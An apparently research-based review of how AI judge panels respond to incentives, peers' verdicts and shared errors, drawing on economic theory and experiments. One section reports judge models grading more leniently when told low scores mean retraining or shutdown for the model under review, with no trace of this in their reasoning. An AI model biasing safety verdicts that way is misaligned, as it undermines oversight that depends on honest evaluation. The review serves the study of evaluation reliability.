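A human reviewer who expects a bonus for matching colleagues can consider it when deciding what to write. A deployed AI judge has fixed parameters and produces a verdict from the item and its instructions. The score the developer records afterward does not change the model. Since the judge has nothing comparable to the reviewer's bonus, the payoff in the economic models must stand for something else.

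### Four sources of pressure

Reward during training is the closest thing an AI evaluator has to a person's payoff. After the model gives verdicts, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the verdicts that scored well more likely. These changes build up over thousands of verdicts and remain in every later job, even if nobody rewards agreement there.

When a developer replaces an AI judge, selection changes who is on the panel without changing how any individual judge marks. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows how this can remove a minority view. Three human examiners marked essays from the Thai bar exam, and on one contested answer they gave marks of 1, 7 and 8. A developer who picks the AI judge closest to the examiners' average would reject any judge that read the rules the way the examiner who gave the 1 did.

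Selecting judges for agreement can also favour useless ones. In the earlier example of rare flaws, two honest judges agree on 87% of items, but a judge that passes everything agrees with an honest one on 89.5%. A developer who adds whichever candidate agrees most with an honest judge will therefore pick the one that passes everything.

Weighting judges' votes by agreement changes the panel's verdict immediately, but not the individual judges' verdicts. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), an evaluation tool, checks statistical outliers for "rogue judges" and offers averages that trim extreme scores. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, takes the median of three scores. Such rules for combining votes or scores affect a judge's behaviour only if the developer later uses the combined verdict to train or replace the judge.

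Finally, a prompt can state what is at stake, such as a reward for matching the other judges. This can change the next verdict, and the effect lasts only while the text stays in the prompt. A record of past rounds can work similarly. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), models with fixed parameters received the rules of a coordination game and their recent results before each move, and groups of them settled on shared conventions.

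### What happens when a prompt states a stake

Promising a model money for correct answers does not seem to improve its accuracy. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. Accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt offered $0.50 per correct answer and 68.1% when it said there was no payment. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, found that tips and threats had no meaningful effect on hard academic questions overall, although results on single questions sometimes changed sharply and unpredictably.

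A stated reward for matching changes answers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 models to name any city, colour, number and so on. Some prompts said the player would be rewarded only for giving the same answer as another player, and others only for giving a different one. The people could earn real money, while the models were only told of a reward. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

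| Stated reward | Two people | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| None for matching or differing | 14% | 58% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% |

When matching was rewarded, 79% of the models' numbers were 1, compared with 6% when it wasn't. But Gemma 3 agreed with itself 92% or 93% of the time regardless of the prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself less often when matching was rewarded (79%) than when it wasn't (89%). The questions had no right answer, so the models never had to give up accuracy to match, and the experiment doesn't show whether a judge would abandon its own evidence to do so.

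These results make sense if a stated reward works mainly as a description of the task. Money for correct answers doesn't change which answer is best, whereas a reward for matching does. If so, judges should also respond when told that one kind of mistake is worse than another.

AI reviewers respond to stated payoffs, but not well. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) had four AI reviewers assess 720 code patches, half of which failed their tests. Each reviewer estimated the chance that a patch would fail, then accepted or rejected it. In one prompt, the researchers told reviewers that both kinds of mistake were equally bad. In another, they said that accepting a bad patch was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, so a reviewer should reject any patch with at least a 9% chance of failing.

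The higher penalty should have changed the decisions but not the estimates, yet the estimates moved by 14 to 17 points on average, in no common direction. Most of this was ordinary variation, since repeating the same prompt moved them by only 2 to 7 points less. Rejecting both patches for an issue, one good and one bad, incurs a penalty of 1, but the reviewers' decisions did worse, incurring between 1.4 and 3.7 per issue. When a program applied the 9% rule to the estimates made under equal penalties, the result fell to between 1.0 and 1.1. GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate estimates when the prompt mentioned no penalties, but its decisions incurred the highest penalty, 3.7, when the penalties were unequal, which means it accepted the bad patch for at least 27% of issues.

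Models that answer questions can also fail to act on the payoffs stated in their prompts. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told six models from 2024 that a right answer scored zero and a wrong one lost a point. Refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of hard science questions. When the prompt presented the same odds as a pure gamble, with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently work out the best choice, but usually didn't when they also had a question to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose, even when the prompt told them to use their own confidence to avoid the penalty.

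The wording of the options can affect how often a model abstains far more than the stake does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to abstain unless their chance of being right exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points, when it should have risen. Larger models may respond better to the threshold. In an earlier case study that Moon cites, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

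### When a verdict has consequences for another model

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open models act as judges and label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four prompts, giving 18,240 verdicts. One prompt mentioned no consequences for the model being judged. The others said that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

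The judges became more lenient on average in all three cases. The largest shift in the main results was on subtly harmful responses, where DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of them when the prompt stated no consequence and 23.3% when it mentioned deployment. A keyword search of that model's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments, so reading the reasoning would not have alerted anyone to their effect.

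The average effect is smaller than the paper reports. The paper says the share of flagged responses fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 points for the nine combinations of judge and consequence on two safety datasets, but its detailed tables give average falls of 0.3 to 2.6 points. The share fell in 46 of the 72 comparisons there, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. Most of the effect comes from HarmBench, where the average fall was 2.7 points, compared with 0.5 on the other dataset. Some of the leniency was an improvement, since Qwen2.5 wrongly flagged 10% of clearly safe HarmBench responses without a stated consequence and 7.3% with one.

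The experiment had no control prompt with an added sentence unrelated to consequences, so part of the shift may come from changing the prompt at all. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports a 4.1-point drop in total score after a prompt change that did not concern stakes. The new instructions asked a judge for its verdict without reasoning and left out several other directions.

Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter, because a harmful model would reach millions of people. But if judges tend to favour the model under review, they would be lenient in all three cases, because a high score always leads to the better outcome for that model. The judge itself stood to gain nothing under any of the prompts, so the results concern sensitivity to context more than payoffs.

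### Whether "incentive" is the right word

Monetary stakes in a prompt can change the length of a language model's answer, but not in the way that a wage would change a worker's effort. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a small Mistral model used an average of 452 tokens (pieces of text) without a stake, 440 when promised money and 470 when threatened with losing money. The promise also raised the model's rating of its own motivation from 81 to 85, while its performance fell slightly. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that incentives have no effect on a model because it has no effort to adjust and each query sets off a fixed process, regardless of any pay mentioned in the prompt.

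A stronger objection is that other parts of a prompt can override the payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four open models play games about pollution, with a full table of payoffs in the prompt. In games where the payoffs favoured polluting, two Qwen models reached that outcome 65% to 90% of the time when the prompt did not describe the players' characters and motives. When the prompt did describe them, for example as an activist or a government, all four models almost never reached it. A judge whose prompt describes it as an independent expert might therefore act independently even if the prompt also offers a reward for agreement.

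An observer can also predict behaviour without referring to incentives. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told a small model how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post, then asked whether it would share the post too. It shared at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared, but 20% to 94% of the time when 20 of 100 had, depending on the post. These responses were enough to predict how posts would spread through a simulated network of such models.

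Economic theory only requires agents to behave as if they thought about their payoffs, and training on a reward tends to produce such behaviour. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model that was given the penalty for errors in its prompt responded to it only weakly. Models that were each trained on one fixed penalty did better, and at high penalties they beat a cut-off applied from outside the model.

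It is therefore reasonable to call a training reward an "incentive", because the reward predicts which way behaviour will change. With selection, the word fits only the panel as a whole, because no individual judge changes. A stake in a prompt is better called an instruction, and a developer has to test how a particular model responds to it.

### Where the assumptions differ

| In the economic models | On an AI panel | Consequence |
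|---|---|---|
| Agents choose the best response to one another | Training makes small changes toward verdicts that scored well | The result depends on where training starts |
| Agents have separate interests | Copies of one model share parameters | A training update changes every copy at once |
| Agents have private evidence | Judges share training data and prompts | Extra judges may add little evidence |
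| Looking costs the agent effort | Looking costs the developer tokens | The cost deters a judge only if training penalizes it |
| Agents may fear for their reputation | Judges may have learned to defer | New instructions can change how much they defer |
| Agents reason about which equilibrium to expect | Judges begin with similar tendencies | They may settle on a worse equilibrium |

The first and last rows matter most when training rewards agreement. Suppose copies of one model train on programs that all contain the same flaw, with the payoff (1 − λ) × accuracy + λ × agreement and λ = 0.7. If each copy flags the flaw with probability p, flagging earns 0.3 + 0.7p on average and passing earns 0.7(1 − p), so flagging earns more only if p is above 29%. If training credits each copy with its own reward, a model that starts at 40% will move toward always flagging the flaw, but one that starts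 at 20% will move toward never flagging it.

Every copy would earn 1 if they all flagged the flaw and only 0.7 if they all passed it. Flagging is also the risk-dominant choice, so Song's rule for choosing among equilibria would select it from either starting point. Training instead moves the copies toward whichever verdict currently earns more, so the outcome depends on where they start. A panel of different models may not solve this problem, because different models often start with similar tendencies. Ballestero and colleagues found that two different models gave the same answer 36% of the time with no reward for matching, compared with 14% for two people.

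Evidence is similarly hard to diversify. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, but the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

The developer pays for an AI judge to look at earlier verdicts, so the judge has no reason of its own to skip them. In the experiment by Belotti and colleagues, the two most accurate models cost less than $0.25 for 20 attempts at a task. A judge may still skip the earlier verdicts if its training favoured short answers.

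AI judges can also defer without fear. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges that received a record with gaps relied on it and missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. When the prompt either included a warning that the record was incomplete or gave it a lower standing, GPT-5.5 and Gemini caught most or all of those faults again. Their false alarms also returned, which suggests that they had switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts rather than weighing the two case by case. A fourth judge, the open model Gemma, barely responded to these prompt changes.

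### Fitting the social-learning model to a panel

In Song's model, every new panel gets fresh evidence about the same lasting state, such as whether one particular program is flawed. The model fits poorly when a panel judges each item once, because the next program has its own state. No later panel benefits from the evidence in this one's verdicts, so results about long-run accuracy don't apply. Results about a single vote still apply, such as the finding that a judge may pass a program it believes is flawed because it expects its peers to pass it.

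Repeated review of one item fits the model better, as when a security team checks the same software library before every release. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes judges that control repeated rounds of revision, and tests what happens when they see earlier scores. But each revision may fix a flaw or add one, so the state can change, whereas the model assumes it is fixed.

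This difficulty doesn't arise when the same type of error recurs. For example, the state could be whether a certain coding pattern is dangerous, which stays the same from one program to the next. Panels that repeatedly encounter the pattern could then learn from a record of earlier verdicts.

In both cases, later panels need fresh evidence. If the same model inspects the same file every week, it will probably notice and miss much the same things, and a hundred verdicts may be little more informative than one. New tests, reports of real failures or a different model could provide the fresh evidence that the theory assumes. The developer also controls what the judges see. Observation is exogenous if the prompt includes a fixed set of earlier verdicts, and closer to endogenous if the judge can choose whether to open old reviews.

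Which version of the theory applies depends on how a panel's judges communicate. If they vote separately, they have private signals, and a reward for agreement can produce herding. If they share their reasoning before voting, they are closer to having a shared signal, and the same reward can improve learning. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes an example in which two of three agents first agreed on a wrong answer. After the agents exchanged their reasoning, one found a mistake in its own work and changed its answer.

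Sharing reasoning differs from sharing a signal. Members of Song's panels interpret the signal correctly and end up with identical beliefs, while an AI judge may overlook a good argument or accept a persuasive bad one. Judges that exchange only their verdicts share even less, because they don't learn the reasons behind them.

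## What people and AI models do when they see others' verdicts

Laboratory games are the most direct test of the theory because an experimenter can pay people for agreement and show them earlier choices at the same time. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) had people take turns announcing which of two states they thought a random draw had selected. Each person had a private signal and knew all the earlier announcements.

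In Hung and Plott's experiment, cascades formed when subjects were paid only for being right, as in earlier experiments. Cascades were much rarer when pay depended on whether the majority was right, although Ali and Kartik later proved that herding can be an equilibrium even among agents who want the whole group to be right. Cascades were again substantial under a third rule, which paid more for matching the majority than for being right and roughly corresponds to λ above one half.

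### Paying people for each match

*Herding with and without payoff externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2007) reports an internet experiment with more than 2,400 people that varied the reward for agreement. In most groups, 20 people chose in turn between investments A and B, only one of which would succeed. A had a 55% chance of succeeding, and each person received a private tip that was right 60% of the time. A correct choice earned 10 tickets in a lottery for cash prizes.

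In some groups, people also earned a bonus for every other member who made the same choice. With a bonus of 0.4 tickets, someone who was wrong along with all 19 others earned 7.6 tickets, less than the 10 for being right alone. With a bonus of 1 ticket, that person earned 19. So in a group of 20, only the larger bonus meets Song's assumption that being wrong with everyone earns more than being right alone.

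The table shows the average number of runs, or unbroken series of identical choices, in a group of 20. It also shows how strongly the majority after two or five people correlated with the final majority.

| Payment besides the 10 tickets for a correct choice | Groups | Runs | Correlation after 2 people | Correlation after 5 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 9.8 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| +0.4 per match | 12 | 8.6 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
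| +1 per match | 6 | 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| −0.4 per earlier match | 26 | 10.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

With the larger bonus, the first two people largely determined the outcome. Six groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the other measures are consistent with this. In 11 of the 18 groups with either bonus, at least 16 of the 20 people chose the same investment.

Drehmann and colleagues measured how uniform and predictable these groups were, not how often they were right. The odds in the game suggest how much such uniformity can reduce accuracy. If all 20 people follow their own tips, the majority is right about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for the whole group if everyone copies the first person, who follows the tip.

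The last row of the table shows the effect of the opposite incentive, a charge for agreeing with predecessors, which resembles the subsidy for dissent that Brandl and colleagues propose. The charge shortened the runs only slightly, but 27% of these groups ended in an exact tie, compared with 9% of those paid only for accuracy.

In another treatment, people earned 0.4 for each later person who made the same choice. The final splits did not differ significantly from those in groups paid only for accuracy, and Drehmann and colleagues conclude that people mostly ignored what their successors would do. This counts against the payments that Smith and colleagues designed, which work only if agents consider whether the next agent will copy them. The bonus may still have had some effect, since the majority after five people correlated with the final majority at 0.71 with the bonus and 0.23 without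 it.

### People who rely too much on their own evidence

People in this experiment herded less than the theory predicts when they were paid only for accuracy. When the earlier choices outweighed a contrary tip, they went against the tip only 34% of the time. A separate sample of 267 management consultants did so only 16% of the time. Drehmann and colleagues report 77% for the people Hung and Plott paid for accuracy, who had an easier task, with ten people in a sequence and more reliable tips.

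When people are reluctant to follow others, those who choose later have more evidence, but these people did not use it well. In a version that also showed what predecessors had earned in other rounds, they chose correctly 56% of the time. Simply following the tip would have given about 60%, and perfectly rational players late in the sequence would have reached about 65%. Herding among such people can therefore reduce an individual's accuracy little or not at all, even though it deprives the group of most of its evidence.

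People also make poor use of earlier choices when they have to pay to see them. In *Social Learning through Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Hyndman, 2012), people could pay to form links that showed them their predecessors' decisions. The experiment's model predicted that people would make better decisions when links had a small cost than when they were free, and the results supported this. Song's model gives the same result for some costs when private beliefs are bounded. But the people who formed links in Hyndman's experiment often predicted less accurately when they did so. Hyndman attributes this partly to a tendency to conform and to herding in the choice of links.

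The harm from paying for agreement may depend on whether the right answer changes. In a 240-person experiment reported in *Conformity and Group Performance*, Abofol (2023) rewarded members of some groups for agreeing with the majority and charged them for disagreeing. These incentives worsened performance in a variable environment but had no significant effect in a stable one. A panel that reviews software after every revision is in a variable environment, because the right verdict can change with each revision.

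### AI models that see a running count

The largest experiment on AI models concerns songs rather than faults. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people listened to unfamiliar songs and could download them. The new version used 168,480 agents, each of them one of 13 models given a short description of a person's age, sex, country and musical tastes.

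Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs and picked four, then read their lyrics and decided which to recommend to others. Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate "worlds" for each model. In one, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any recommendations. In eight others, 720 agents per world saw how many recommendations each song had received so far in that world. In the remaining eight, agents also saw the titles sorted by those counts.

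Hashemi and colleagues measured herding by how far each song's share of recommendations moved away from its share in the world without counts. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

divergence = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is a song's share in a world with counts, q is its share without them, and the sum runs over all the songs. The divergence is zero if the counts change nothing.

On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure when agents saw the counts, and about four times when the counts also set the order. These multiples exaggerate the difference, because divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in shares. Suppose two songs would each get half the recommendations without counts. If the counts raise one song's share to 60% among people, a divergence four times as large among models means a share of about 70%, and one nine times as large about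 79%.

The multiple is lower for ordered lists because the order affected people more than models. Judging from the reported figures, ordering the list multiplied people's divergence by three or four and the models' by about 1.65. People tend to choose songs near the top of a list. Most of the models showed little of this preference when they saw no counts, so they were probably responding mainly to the counts.

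Models that reason at length before answering herded less. When agents saw the counts, divergence was 2.4 times as large without such reasoning as with it, and 3.2 times as large when the counts also set the order. With ordered lists, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. Models that scored higher on a general index of ability also diverged less. The reasoning models were mostly the more capable ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of ability.

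Early choices had lasting effects. For all 13 models, when the lists were ordered, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the world without counts did. Eight worlds run with the same model under the same conditions also favoured different songs. Measured by these differences, the reasoning models were on average only slightly more unpredictable than people, while the other models were more than twice as unpredictable.

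Herding among people tended to correct itself. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half of the choices than in the first. Among the models, the change varied in direction and averaged close to zero when the songs were ordered by count, even though reasoning models herded less. A longer experiment might have shown some correction.

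### What the song experiment implies for judges

A song has no correct verdict, so an agent that departs from its independent taste isn't necessarily making a mistake. The agents were deciding what to recommend to others, and a song's popularity is reasonable evidence of what others like. A count of earlier "sound" verdicts on a program is also evidence, but whether the program is sound is a matter of fact, so a judge that follows the count can be wrong.

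The comparison with people is also loose. The people heard music, chose how many songs to sample and downloaded the ones they liked, while the models read lyrics, opened exactly four songs and made recommendations. Each world contained copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how a mixed panel would behave. The experiment also didn't reward agreement or accuracy. The models herded without any reward for coordinating, and a reward for agreement might increase the herding.

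In the study by Hashemi and colleagues, agents could recommend only songs they had opened, so a song that fell behind early had fewer chances to recover. When the researchers let agents open 12 songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability fell, though the main patterns remained. A common arrangement in code review works in much the same way. If reviewers use earlier flags to decide which files to open, a fault in an unflagged file may go unnoticed because nobody opens that file.

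### How much weight models give to other verdicts

To tell whether a model follows others too much, an experimenter has to know how much weight the others' verdicts deserve. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses a cascade game in which the experimenter knows this. Each of nine models received one piece of private evidence and the verdicts of one to three advisers, then chose between two equally likely answers and stated its confidence. The private evidence and each adviser were equally reliable, at 55% in a legal task, 67% in a medical task and 70% in an investment task.

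A weight of 1 means a piece of evidence changes the model's confidence by as much as Bayes' rule requires. In the medical and investment tasks, the models gave all the evidence too little weight, between 0.57 and 0.85. In the legal task, they gave private evidence a weight of 0.81 and each adviser about 1.55. The paper interprets this as a shift, under high uncertainty, from weighing evidence to something like human conformity under social pressure.

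The effect looks smaller when the weights are converted into the reliability that the models' confidence implies.

| Task | Stated reliability of each source | Implied for private evidence | Implied for an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 54% | 58% |
| Medical | 67% | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 67% | 65% |

The advisers' stated reliability varied by 15 points, but the models treated it as if it varied by only seven. They might have paid too little attention to the stated figure, which would make them trust weak advisers too much and strong ones too little even without a social motive. Each level of reliability also came with a different subject (law, medicine or investment), so some of the difference may be due to the subject rather than uncertainty.

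Even a small bias of this kind can decide a verdict when evidence is weak. When one adviser contradicted the private evidence, the two cancelled out, so both answers were equally good. The models sided with the adviser 60% of the time in the legal task, 46% in the medical one and 39% in the investment one. They gave the same weight to human and AI advisers.

In this game, the instructions stated how reliable each adviser was without other information, so the models did not have to work out whether the advisers had copied one another, as they would in a real sequence. Once a herd has formed, each further verdict should get zero weight. A judge that gives every verdict in a herd even the lowest weight in this experiment will soon be almost certain of an answer that rests on two or three inspections.

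### Whether herding is an artefact of the experiment

Experiments of this kind may exaggerate herding, because a model that recognises a famous experiment may reproduce its textbook result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviews 576 simulations of social behaviour and tests whether six leading models can infer the purpose of each from its instructions. They did so in 65% of cases overall and in about 84% of cases for studies of conformity.

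To test this, the same work repeated a herding experiment by Cho and colleagues. In the original, a model answered a question and then read a tally of how many other agents had chosen each option. In the new version, the model joined a round-table discussion and had to work out the others' opinions from what they wrote. Herding weakened and in some configurations disappeared. The odds that a model changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high after a tally as after a discussion. For example, if 30% of answers changed after a discussion, about 40% would change after a tally.

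The new version made the experiment harder to recognise, but it also made the majority harder to see. A model that can't tell what most others think has less to follow, so the result doesn't establish that recognition caused the original effect.

*The PIMMUR Principles* mainly examines whether researchers can learn anything about human society from simulations, and a tally in a prompt is a poor substitute for social life in such simulations. But a developer's tool may show a panel of AI judges exactly this kind of tally. Herding that appears only with a tally is still a problem for that panel, whatever causes it. The finding is more reassuring for panels whose members discuss an item at length, provided that discussion also leads them to better answers.

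### Debates that make answers worse

Discussion often fails to improve answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates among three agents, using ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents answered separately, then read one another's answers and reasoning and revised their own over two rounds. The table compares the accuracy of the majority answer before and after the debate.

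| Questions | Combinations that improved | Combinations that got worse | Range of changes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0 | 10 | −8.0 to −0.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 3 | 7 | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6 | 4 | −6.8 to +4.4 |

Many of these changes are within the margin of error. The largest fall was from 40% to 28% on general knowledge, for a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. The score for three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, changed by less than one point on every set of questions. No combination did clearly better after debating than GPT-4o-mini did alone. All three models were small even at the time, and stronger models may give different results.

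Debate did better in mathematics, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation step by step. The common-sense questions required choosing the most natural of several plausible answers, so an agent had little to check a persuasive argument against. Code reviewers face both situations. They can run a program on an input that supposedly crashes it, but they have to weigh arguments about whether a design is too risky.

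When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This could happen even if they were no easier to mislead than to correct, since a group that starts out 75% right has three times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. The fall in the majority's accuracy is better evidence of harm because it reflects both kinds of change.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given it. This is partly sensible, because an answer that two others reject is more likely to be wrong, but it can also make a panel miss a fault that only one reviewer has found.

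Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the agents to maximize a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The instruction did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases these changes increased. As in the experiments on stated stakes, promising a reward for accuracy did not make the models more accurate.

In Hussain and Nielbo's work on 23 models, which Hashemi and colleagues cite, methods that protected models from wrong peers generally also made them less willing to accept correct ones. Reasoning helped models both resist wrong peers and accept correct ones on questions whose answers they could work out, but the trade-off remained on very hard science questions and questions of pure factual recall.

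## Shared mistakes among AI judges that work separately

Judges that can't see one another's votes can't copy them, but they can still make the same mistakes. Several studies have measured how often this happens when judges work separately and aren't rewarded for agreeing.

### The effective number of votes

Let φ be the correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if the two always err on the same items. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, the share of items that both get wrong is

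p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two judges that each err on 32% of items would both err on about 10% if their errors were independent. With an error correlation of φ = 0.391, they both err on about 19%.

Adding judges averages away the errors peculiar to each one, but not the errors they share. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the standard result for judges that are all equally correlated. The variance of the average error of k judges is φ + (1 − φ)/k times that of a single judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n, and setting the two equal gives

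effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with φ = 0.391 count for 9/4.128 = 2.18 votes. Five such judges count for 1.95 votes and a hundred for 2.52. However many judges are added, the total stays below 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Three independent judges with the panel's average accuracy would have reached about 75%.

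All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right, compared with 63.1% of majority verdicts when at least one judge disagreed. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more reliable, but their error rate of 9.1% is far above the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of these they chose the same wrong label.

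Kohli repeated the test on two similar collections and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies.

| Items | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

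Changing the prompt's wording or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference on MNLI. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the count to 1.94.

### What the independent-voting benchmark measures

The last column of the table comes from a simulation. Kohli estimated how often each judge gives each label for each correct answer, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. The simulation then drew nine independent votes per item at those rates and took the majority. On MNLI, the real panel scored 22 points lower than the simulated one.

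A shortfall like this can arise even if the judges' errors are independent on each item. Suppose nine judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 95% of the time on half of the items and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 67.5%, and a benchmark based only on that average predicts that the majority will be right 87% of the time. The majority is actually right 63% of the time, because it gets almost all of the easy half right and most of the misleading half wrong. The average correlation between the judges' errors is 0.34 and the panel has 2.4 effective votes, close to Kohli's results.

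Kohli's three difficulty levels should remove some of this effect, but they are based on how much people disagree. An item that is clear to people but misleads models still counts as easy, so the benchmark can't distinguish errors caused by dependence between judges from errors caused by items that mislead models in general. The panel's verdicts are less accurate in either case.

Using majority opinion as the truth is also a problem on ambiguous items. If 45 people choose one label and 40 another, a judge that sides with the 40 is marked wrong. But ambiguity can't fully explain the judges' shared mistakes, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

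In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compare the share of judges that give each label with the share of people who do, rather than choosing a single correct label. On the same three collections, a panel of 32 models came about as close to the human shares as two to four randomly chosen people would. By Kohli's measure, the panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

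Kohli estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, based on ten labels drawn at random for each item. The draws are independent for any given item, so the entire loss comes from some items being harder than others. A panel of models should be compared with that figure rather than with the number of models in it. But this comparison favours people, because a mistake that most people share becomes the correct label. It then never counts as a human error, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong.

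### What pairwise correlations leave out

The formula uses correlations between pairs of judges, which don't determine how often the panel's majority is right. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of the items, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. All the correlations are zero, so the formula gives three effective votes. In one such panel, all three judges are wrong on a quarter of the items and exactly one is wrong on each remaining item, so the majority is right 75% of the time. In another, no judge is wrong on a quarter of the items and exactly two are wrong on each remaining item, so the majority is right only 25% of the time.

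Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports that all 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but Chen also found more joint failures than predicted on a harder set of mathematics problems and on programming tasks.

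Whether models all fail on the same question also depends on the answer format. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions, although at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly in multiple-choice form. With four options, a large group will usually include a lucky guess. That is even more likely when the only options are "sound" and "flawed", so if only one judge on a panel is correct, it may have guessed.

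A panel's majority vote can be wrong even when some of its models are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A panel with a low effective count can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product labels. They had only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Voting helps less when one member is much better than the rest, because the weaker members can outvote it.

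### When agreement is a usable sign of correctness

Agreement is most informative when there are many ways to be wrong. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) points out that a strong but mistaken consensus requires most of the votes to go to one wrong answer. If errors always split evenly between two wrong answers, neither can get more than half of the votes, so any answer that does must be right. Actual errors were more concentrated, typically as if there were only 1.3 to 1.5 wrong answers. A judge that can say only "sound" or "flawed" can be wrong in only one way, so agreement alone can't guarantee that a verdict is right.

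Ding's results fit this account. The correlation between self-agreement and correctness was 0.31 to 0.59 on mathematics problems, where the answer could be any whole number up to 999. It was lower, at 0.20 to 0.38, on science questions with four options.

Agreement is also not very informative when a model nearly always agrees with itself. On 77% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts. It was the most consistent model on these questions and had the lowest correlation. Those high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time, as noted earlier, compared with 28% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Some of the agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of questions.

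Ding did find agreement useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once a model's attempts agreed cut the number of attempts by 60% without making the majority answer less accurate.

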